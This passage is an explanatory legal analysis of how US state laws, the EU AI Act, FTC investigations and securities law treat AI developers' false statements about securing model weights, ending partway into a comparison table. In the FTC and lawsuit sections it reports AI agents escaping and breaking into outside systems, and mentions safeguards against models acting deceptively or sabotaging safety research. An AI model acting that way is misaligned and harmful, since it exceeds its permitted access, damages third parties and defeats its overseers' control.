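The sponsors argued that the bill required little beyond what the companies had already promised. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed, calling the requirements "not onerous" and broadly in line with procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

Opponents thought lawmakers were regulating the technology too early. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models "even before training begins". That overstated the June draft, which required "reasonable assurance" and said this did not mean certainty. But the objection to the timing was reasonable, because before training a developer knows far more about its buildings and access rules than about what the model will be able to do.

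AI developers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it and argued that the federal government should regulate the most capable models because those models matter to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He thought focusing on large models could give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to signed statements or to protecting weights before training. In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary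 and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose another approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). In September 2025 he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53.

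## State and European laws against false statements by AI developers, 2025 and 2026

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and penalizes them for making false statements about how they do so. It omits the signed certificates and mandatory pre-training protections in the earlier SB 1047, which was vetoed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach". The law took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027.

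### What California developers must publish about their weights

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

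SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could satisfy the duty to describe its security by truthfully describing weak protections. But a developer must also comply with its own framework. If the framework says that everyone with access to the model weights uses a physical key, California can enforce that rule even though no law required the company to adopt it. The White House commitments of 2023 had no such enforcement. The drawback is that a company faces less legal risk if it promises only "appropriate access controls", which it can hardly fail to provide.

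Developers may redact details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the unredacted text with the company's systems, but customers and investors could not.

SB 53 ties none of its deadlines to the start of a training run. A developer reports on a new model when releasing it and reviews its framework once a year. The framework does cover unreleased weights, so an established developer will have a public description of its security in force when a run begins, but that description may be out of date because the company has 30 days to publish a material change. If a developer dropped its physical-key rule on 1 March and started training the next day, outsiders could rely on the old rule for the first four weeks of the run. A well-funded start-up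 with little revenue would not have to publish a framework, even if its weights were very valuable.

### When a false statement breaks the law

SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one could break this part of the law without owing a penalty under it.

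A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A lie about access to the weights might count as a statement about managing such a risk, but the state would have to explain how theft of the weights could lead to harm on that scale. The rule about frameworks is much easier to apply. If the framework promises physical keys for everyone and the developer announces that it follows the framework, forty exemptions from that promise could make the announcement false.

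The law covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so a developer could not rely on the argument that helped Patrick Thompson in the Supreme Court, that his statements were misleading but not false. For example, if the forty exemptions belonged to contractors, the literal truth of "all our engineers use physical keys" would be a poor defence.

The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An officer who knew about the exemptions could not meet either condition. One who ignored two warnings might have sincerely believed the statement but would struggle to show that this was reasonable. One whose staff checked carefully and missed the exemptions would probably be excused. The standard is therefore close to negligence. A violation is easier to prove than fraud, but the standard is more forgiving than the FTC's deception test, which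 even a careful mistake can violate.

The exemption covers only statements. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates SB 53 even if everyone at the company thought it was complying. California could therefore bring a case over the forty exemptions without proving what any officer knew.

The penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The developer pays the penalty, and the law does not require a named officer to sign the framework. The state could also sue over the same statement under its consumer protection laws, because SB 53 leaves other laws in place.

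### How the bill became weaker

The maximum penalty was $10 million until the legislature amended the bill shortly before the final vote. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature responded to opponents' concerns by cutting the penalty, adding the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing independent audits that would have started in 2030.

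Three business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, still thought $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error". They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. This would make sense for a missing web page, but it would have made the ban on false statements ineffective, because a company could have lied until someone noticed and then avoided a penalty by correcting the lie.

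Anthropic supported the bill and said it put the principle of "trust but verify" into practice. The disclosure rules let outsiders read a developer's claims, but without the audits they have little means of verifying them.

The legislature also narrowed the incidents that developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. One provision covers the theft of model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so it would not require a developer to report that foreign spies had copied and studied a model. A theft could also qualify by leading to a catastrophe, including one that caused only property damage, but a fall in the company's share price does not count as damage.

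California may therefore learn of a theft only after someone has used the stolen model to cause harm. The SEC's disclosure rules would probably require a publicly traded developer to tell its investors much earlier.

### Protection for employees who report a lie

An employee who knows that a security claim is false may be the state's best source of evidence. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting a suspected violation of the law to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or retaliate against them if they do. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law.

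The engineer in charge of the physical keys would probably qualify for protection from retaliation. This part of the law uses a wider definition of an incident, which includes thefts of model weights that damage property without hurting anyone. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates.

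The late amendments removed contractors from these protections, which therefore do not cover outside testers and auditors, who may be the first to notice a weakness. SB 53 also gives employees no share of any penalty, so an engineer at an AI developer would have to report a false statement mostly out of conscience, whereas Kevin Berich had a strong financial reason to report MORSECORP's false score under the False Claims Act.

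### New York rewrites its law

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act copies much of SB 53, including the ban on false statements and the exemption for reasonable ones.

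The original RAISE Act covered only false statements that a developer "knowingly" made, as the National Law Review noted, so the new ban can also cover careless ones. But the original also listed theft of model weights among the incidents a developer might have to report, even if nobody was hurt, while the amended Act uses California's narrow definition of a reportable incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

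The amendment added one requirement that applies before training. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its major owners and three contacts, but it does not cover security. The company renews the filing every two years or when the information changes, not before each training run.

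The requirement could still become important, because the filing must also contain "all the information required by the office" that administers the Act, and that office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. It could try to add a question about who can access the weights, although developers would probably argue that the legislature intended only a simple registration. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it leaves false information in the filing uncorrected, on top of any other penalty under the Act.

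New York has begun preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The office within the Department of Financial Services opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

### Illinois adds an auditor

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, but the audits do not start until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins.

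This paragraph describes the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted framework. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and examines the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

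This audit requirement is closer to an outside check on a security claim than anything in the California or New York laws. An auditor who compared the access list with the key records could find the forty exemptions in an afternoon. But the audit is annual, so the auditor might find them only after a training run had ended. An auditor could also treat forty exemptions as minor under the wording "substantially complied".

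### The European Union's larger fines

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can request information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently answers with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

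Article 99 separately sets lower maximum fines, generally €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for giving false information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI products.

Unlike California, the EU also requires providers of the most capable models to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Lawyers could argue about the word "adequate" as they did about "reasonable" in *LabMD*, but the requirement gives the Commission a reason to ask specific questions. A developer that told the Commission, without checking, that everyone used a physical key could then be fined for negligence.

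The EU can also learn about a model before training begins. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for the Act's strictest rules, and a company planning a very large training run may know this in advance. The Act presumes that a model meets the threshold if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The notification concerns computing power, not security, though the Commission could follow it with questions. It is less clear how much the Commission can demand about a model still in training, because the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market.

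The table compares the main penalties for false statements. It leaves out the separate fines for false registration details in New York and Illinois.

| Law | Statement covered | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the developer's framework | No intent needed, but statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
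| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to the Commission on request | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |

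### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group said the model had reached the "high risk" threshold and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

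OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework and that high cybersecurity risk alone did not trigger the safeguards. But it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI's explanation may be right, but the dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow. A developer can draft an unclear rule and later choose the reading that suits it. A sincere and reasonable belief in that reading would help excuse a false statement about compliance, but it would not excuse a failure to comply, so a court would still have to decide what the framework required. A more specific rule, such as one requiring everyone to use a physical key, would leave much less room for dispute.

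In late September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over a different matter, as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the state was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

In November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes the safety claims at issue as allegedly deceptive. The suit shows that the state is willing to challenge a leading developer's statements,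 but its central allegation is about controlling models rather than preventing thieves from copying them.

### The federal effort to displace state laws

These state laws may not last. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" federal system to replace the patchwork of state AI laws. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflicted with that policy. In an early account, ML Strategies found no public sign that the task force had acted yet.

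The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Federal law overrides state law (pre-emption) only if Congress has passed a statute that does so or an agency has made a valid rule under one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but a later Congress could still pass such a moratorium.

The order also told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The agency issued a proposed policy statement in July 2026. The order's theory is that a state that makes companies distort their models' answers may be forcing them to deceive users. This theory fits SB 53 poorly, because that law does not regulate models' answers and itself forbids developers to deceive people. A policy statement also gives only the agency's view of the law and does not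 bind courts.

The Trump administration has favoured self-regulation. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that by October 2026 companies were starting to adopt a voluntary safety framework that Trump had laid out. The FTC could treat a false claim to follow this framework as deceptive, as it could with the White House commitments of 2023. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers could avoid that risk by making no public claims.

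### Can a state make a developer speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Trump raised this concern in his order, which told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information.

States have some freedom to require factual disclosures from businesses. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a lawyer include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about fees in an advertisement. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ordered a lower court to block parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the requirement probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial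 questions.

A developer could use *X Corp.* to challenge the parts of SB 53 that concern catastrophic risk. Whether a model might help kill more than 50 people is a disputed prediction, and some developers think such fears are exaggerated. The challenge would be much weaker against the parts on securing model weights, because who can open a file and whether they need a physical key are matters of fact. The law also lets each company describe its own practices and redact anything that would help an attacker.

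The ban on false statements is easier to defend than the duty to publish, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud or misleading advertising. A developer might reply that an essay about AI risk contributes to public debate and is not an advertisement. It could also cite *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court gave some protection even to lies when it struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. These arguments would help a chief executive who made an overconfident prediction in an essay more than a company that told customers its model weights were protected by security measures that did not exist.

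### Proposals for power over training itself

Some lawmakers now want state officials to be able to intervene before or during a training run. In late October 2026, two New York legislators introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0. It would require state-licensed examiners to assess developers' safety practices and let state officials limit the computing power used for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. That would close the gap for well-funded developers with little revenue.

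Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed similar federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. That suspicion is fair, since an established developer can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new rival can, but it is not a reason to think the checks would fail.

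If the federal government had the power to block training runs, the law on false security statements would be much stronger. Lying to a federal agency is a crime under section 1001 only if the lie could matter to a government decision, and no official currently decides whether a developer's weights are secure enough to begin a training run. If an official had to make that decision, a false answer about who could copy the weights would plainly be material.

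## AI developers' security statements under investigation in 2026

In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about their safeguards, security incidents and marketing. A month later Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, which made its security statements subject to a stricter law.

### What developers say about protecting their weights

Many of the most specific claims date from 2025. That May, Anthropic said that two people had to approve access to its model weights and that it limited how fast data could leave the computers holding them. Both claims describe existing safeguards, so an investigator could check them. An older Anthropic web page, *Security controls including securing model weights*, is much vaguer and describes the company as "a consistent advocate" for stronger security at AI developers.

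OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework mostly sets rules for the company's own conduct. For example, OpenAI promises to halt development if a model reaches the "critical" level of capability, until the company has set a suitable security standard. This comes close to making security a condition of training, but OpenAI decides when a model has reached that level.

| Developer | What it said | Kind of statement | What would make it false |
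|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two people must approve access to the weights | Fact | One person can open them alone |
| Anthropic | It is "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights | Opinion, with some factual content | Its own tests show that ordinary criminals could get in |
| Anthropic | It is "a consistent advocate" for better security | Praise | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI | It will halt development of a "critical" model until it has a security standard for it | Promise | OpenAI never meant to keep it |
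| Google DeepMind | It recommends security "generally aligned with" RAND's levels | Recommendation | Google DeepMind does not really recommend it |

In 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The new version separates what Anthropic commits to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and presents some of its plans as public goals. A company that misses a goal is harder to accuse of lying than one that breaks a commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes both the charge that the change broke earlier promises and the reply that people should judge a revision on its merits, even if it loosens a commitment. That is a reasonable way to judge policy, but it doesn't help a customer who relied on the old wording.

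### Disputes over what the companies disclosed and promised

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was probably a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

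After a hacker broke into OpenAI's systems, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, warned the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign spies. OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the break-in before he joined. OpenAI was probably within the law when it did not disclose the break-in publicly, since it had no public shareholders and the hacker had taken no personal data. It would have faced more legal risk if it had told customers or investors that nobody had broken into its systems.

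The dispute over Anthropic concerned a change it made on 14 May 2025, when it removed "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that its next security standard had to protect against. The term covered people who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. About a week later, the company announced that it had put the standard in place.

Anthropic described the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, doubted this because the company had not said how many employees had such access. The exclusion would be large if most of its researchers had it.

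The change could have determined whether the later announcement was true. If an engineer with routine access could have copied the weights without help, Anthropic might have met the new standard but not the old one. Anthropic had published the exclusion before making the announcement, so it would be hard to show that the announcement deceived anyone who could be expected to read the policy. Customers who saw only the announcement would have a better argument.

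A third dispute arose in November 2025 over the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a team at Google or Amazon could get the model weights if the company's executives approved, although Anthropic's policy promised protection against corporate spies. The post objects that Anthropic's practice does not match its written commitment, though it does not call the arrangement especially reckless. A misrepresentation case would also begin with such a mismatch.

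The response from inside Anthropic was that the company was broadly meeting the standard, which covered partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but were not permitted to open the weights. This does not settle what happens if a partner's executives give that permission. Under another reading of the policy, cloud companies are outside suppliers with their own safeguards. An attestation naming every company able to open the weights would avoid much of this argument.

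### What the FTC is asking for

The FTC's investigation began in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside computer systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House.

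On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long. These are subpoenas that the agency can ask a court to enforce. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands the next day, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency is seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing.

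The marketing documents matter most for false security claims because FTC staff can compare them with the incident records to see whether a company described its safeguards accurately. The demands could also cover statements about the security of model weights, but nobody has reported that the agency is focusing on these, and the incidents that prompted the investigation involved models escaping rather than being stolen.

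The FTC has published no allegations. Its general theory is that the companies may have treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. If an escaped agent attacked another company, an unfairness case may fail because the FTC would have to show injury to consumers. A deception case would avoid that problem.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has previously taken a strict view of what counts as unfair. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he did not think the FTC had proved the necessary injury. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that in September 2026 he said companies are responsible for what their agents do. The two positions are compatible, because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents. But his earlier doubts suggest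 that he may prefer a deception case if the documents support one.

Zweifel-Keegan also lists METR among the reported subjects of the investigation. If that is right, the FTC may also examine what outside evaluators say about developers.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day and had already warned them to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. OpenAI also received a document demand, but the FTC has confirmed more steps against Anthropic than against any other developer.

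By early December 2026 the FTC had announced no charges, and the demands for testimony were its latest publicly reported step.

Executives at both companies could now face an obstruction charge if they hide information from the open investigation, as Joseph Sullivan did at Uber. Suppose a security chief at Anthropic or OpenAI learns that forty engineers are exempt from the physical-key rule, and one of the FTC's questions covers such exemptions. A security chief who helps conceal them from the agency could be charged with obstruction even if the company never advertised the rule.

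Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that in early October announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and fix them. It is unclear whether the mandate is legally binding. But a company that knowingly makes a false report to the task force could violate section 1001, even if it could lawfully have refused to report.

### What Anthropic told investors

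Anthropic's offering was the largest in history. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors would buy 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in total. Anthropic sold about $79.4 billion worth of the shares, and existing shareholders sold the rest.

Anthropic had to describe the risks of buying its shares in its IPO filing, and that section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The filing includes an unusually direct admission that Anthropic went ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and might do so again (Johnson, 2026, *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*). Anthropic also warned that its safeguards might be inadequate and that it might struggle to get insurance for some security incidents.

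The admission protects Anthropic better than a purely hypothetical warning like Alphabet's, because Anthropic told investors that the gaps already existed.

Investors could not tell from the words "limitations or gaps" whether a gap was trivial or would let a criminal gang copy the weights. Judge Engelmayer accepted warnings that admitted less in SolarWinds' 2018 offering, so Anthropic would have a good defence if an investor complained only about missing detail. The defence would be weaker if managers knew of a gap so serious that the general phrase was misleading.

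Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, told Johnson that Anthropic was "moving ahead pretty much as fast as humanly possible" despite the risks it had listed. That criticism may be fair, but a deception case is harder to make because the company disclosed its conduct.

### Liability without proof of intent

A company that sells shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the SEC. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect. They can also sue if it omitted a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Anthropic's registration statement took effect on 18 November 2026.

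The buyers do not have to prove scienter, and most do not have to show that they read the document. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described the issuing company's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". The law is strict because the company controls the information and asks strangers to buy shares based on it.

Directors, the officers who sign the statement (normally not including the CISO) and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable. Unlike the company, they can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true.

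If a registration statement said that everyone with access to the weights used a physical key, but forty people did not when it took effect, the company could be liable under section 11 even if its staff had checked carefully and missed them. A chief executive who had asked sensible questions before relying on that check would probably not be liable. If the company had instead exempted those people a week later, section 11 would not apply, because the statement was true when it took effect.

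Buyers can generally recover the amount by which their shares have fallen below the offering price. Someone who bought 1,000 of Anthropic's shares at $83 and sold them at $63 before suing could claim $20,000. The company could reduce that sum by proving that something other than the false claim, such as a general fall in technology shares, caused part of the loss. With 980 million shares in the offering, each dollar of loss per share could add up to $980 million to the buyers' combined claims. A false security claim that never affected the share price would cost the company little or nothing under this law.

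Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). This is easy at first but becomes much harder once employees and early investors start selling other shares. Buyers cannot sue more than three years after the offering.

Section 11 also covers some omissions that Rule 10b-5(b) does not, because *Macquarie* limited the rule to false statements and half-truths. A company making its first offering has to disclose the main risks to its business, and it can be liable under Section 11 for leaving one out.

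### Promises in a first public offering

The federal protection for forward-looking statements excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It therefore does not cover a company that tells investors in connection with its offering, "We will reach level 4 before our next training run," though it would otherwise seem to. The usual explanation is that investors have no past public reports to help them judge a newcomer's forecasts.

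Despite the exclusion, courts can still protect forecasts in a first offering under a similar doctrine they developed, in which specific warnings can make a forecast immaterial. Now that Anthropic is a public company, the federal protection can also cover promises in its later reports. Neither protection covers false statements about a company's current safeguards.

### Private investors, OpenAI and SpaceX

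AI developers were subject to securities fraud law long before they considered listing their shares. Rule 10b-5 applies to the sale of any security, including shares that a start-up sells privately to a few funds. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of deceiving private investors who had put in more than $40 million. They alleged that he told investors AI completed users' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

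A developer that lied to a private fund about who could copy its weights could face similar charges. To sue for fraud, the fund would have to prove scienter and its own reliance on the lie, neither of which section 11 usually requires. However, large investors can ask for written promises about security in the purchase contract, and suing over a broken promise may not require proof of fraud.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Section 11 will apply only if a registration statement takes effect.

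SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, so Section 11 covers material statements about its AI business in the registration statement. But SpaceX's terms send shareholder disputes to arbitration and a Texas business court and forbid class actions, in which many investors sue together. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect a challenge to these terms and think the terms could leave SpaceX with an impractical number of separate arbitrations. If the terms survive, an investor with a small loss would have little reason to sue over a false security claim, but the SEC could still bring a case in court.

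### The nonprofits' suit and other cases

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the escape of hundreds of OpenAI's agents in July and alleges that the company did not discover the attack until days later.

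The plaintiffs brought the suit under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI. They quote the companies' executives on the dangers of AI, so they are mainly using the companies' warnings against them, whereas a case over false security claims would use the companies' reassurances.

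The nonprofits that filed the complaint first have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court made this easier for organizations by ruling that staff time spent responding to a business practice can count as such a loss. Persuading a judge to freeze an entire line of research will probably be much harder.

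The same law could support a narrower case about security. It treats a practice as "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. A customer who paid for a service because of a false claim about its security could ask for a refund and a court order to stop the company from making the claim. A plaintiff might also argue that a false statement under SB 53 was an "unlawful" practice, although developers would reply that the legislature left enforcement of SB 53 to the Attorney General.

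Other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over related matters. On 14 October, a group of state attorneys general accused it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That case alleges false reassurance about harm to users rather than theft of the model. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a separate suit over attacks by OpenAI's agents. California's own suit, filed in November, is mainly about OpenAI's control of its models.

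As far as public reports show, no court had held an AI developer liable for misstating its own security by early December 2026. Most of these cases were less than three months old, so the lack of a ruling is little indication of how strong such a claim would be.

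## One pre-training attestation tested against each law

An invented example is the easiest way to compare these laws. Suppose a developer plans to start a training run on 1 April. On 1 March its CISO signs a statement containing these sentences:

- "We protect our model weights to a high standard."
- "Only 60 named people can reach them, and every access needs two approvals."
- "We will meet RAND level 4 before training ends."

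On 26 February, an internal review found 300 accounts with access to the storage system that will hold the weights. None of them needed a second approval. The CISO read the review before signing the attestation.

### What each sentence commits the developer to

A judge in an investor suit would probably treat "a high standard" as puffery, as Judge Engelmayer treated SolarWinds' "heavy-duty hygiene". The FTC would be less forgiving. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* points out that the agency considers the overall message to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer", so it would read the phrase together with the false details beside it. On its own, the sentence gives a reader almost no information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored companies' commitments and gave no credit for general good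 practice in cybersecurity, only for controls around the model weights.

The sentence about access makes a factual claim and creates most of the developer's legal risk. The existence of 300 accounts does not quite disprove it, because 60 engineers could have five accounts each. The missing second approval is much harder to explain.

A defence lawyer could also argue that the attestation is literally true, because the weights do not exist on 1 March and so nobody can reach them. This argument would be unlikely to succeed under laws that cover misleading statements, but Patrick Thompson's success in the Supreme Court suggests it might be worth trying under laws that cover only false ones. The developer could rule out the argument by naming the storage system instead of the weights.

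Suppose the developer removes the extra accounts and turns on second approvals by 31 March. The statement was still false when the CISO signed it, but the weights would never have been exposed in the way the review described. A case would then depend on whether anyone made a decision in March because of the statement.

The last sentence is a promise, so it is fraudulent only if the CISO did not mean it or knew the developer could not keep it. The review is weak evidence of that, since a company with poor controls in February may sincerely hope to improve them. A construction schedule would be better evidence. If training ends in July and the CISO knows the builders will not finish the secure building until December, the promise is a lie. Even then, the developer could argue about what level 4 requires, because RAND's own experts disagreed about it.

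### The same sentence told to different people

The table covers only the sentence about access and assumes that it was material to whoever received it.

| Recipient | Who can act | State of mind | Is a loss needed? | Maximum penalty | Is the CISO exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
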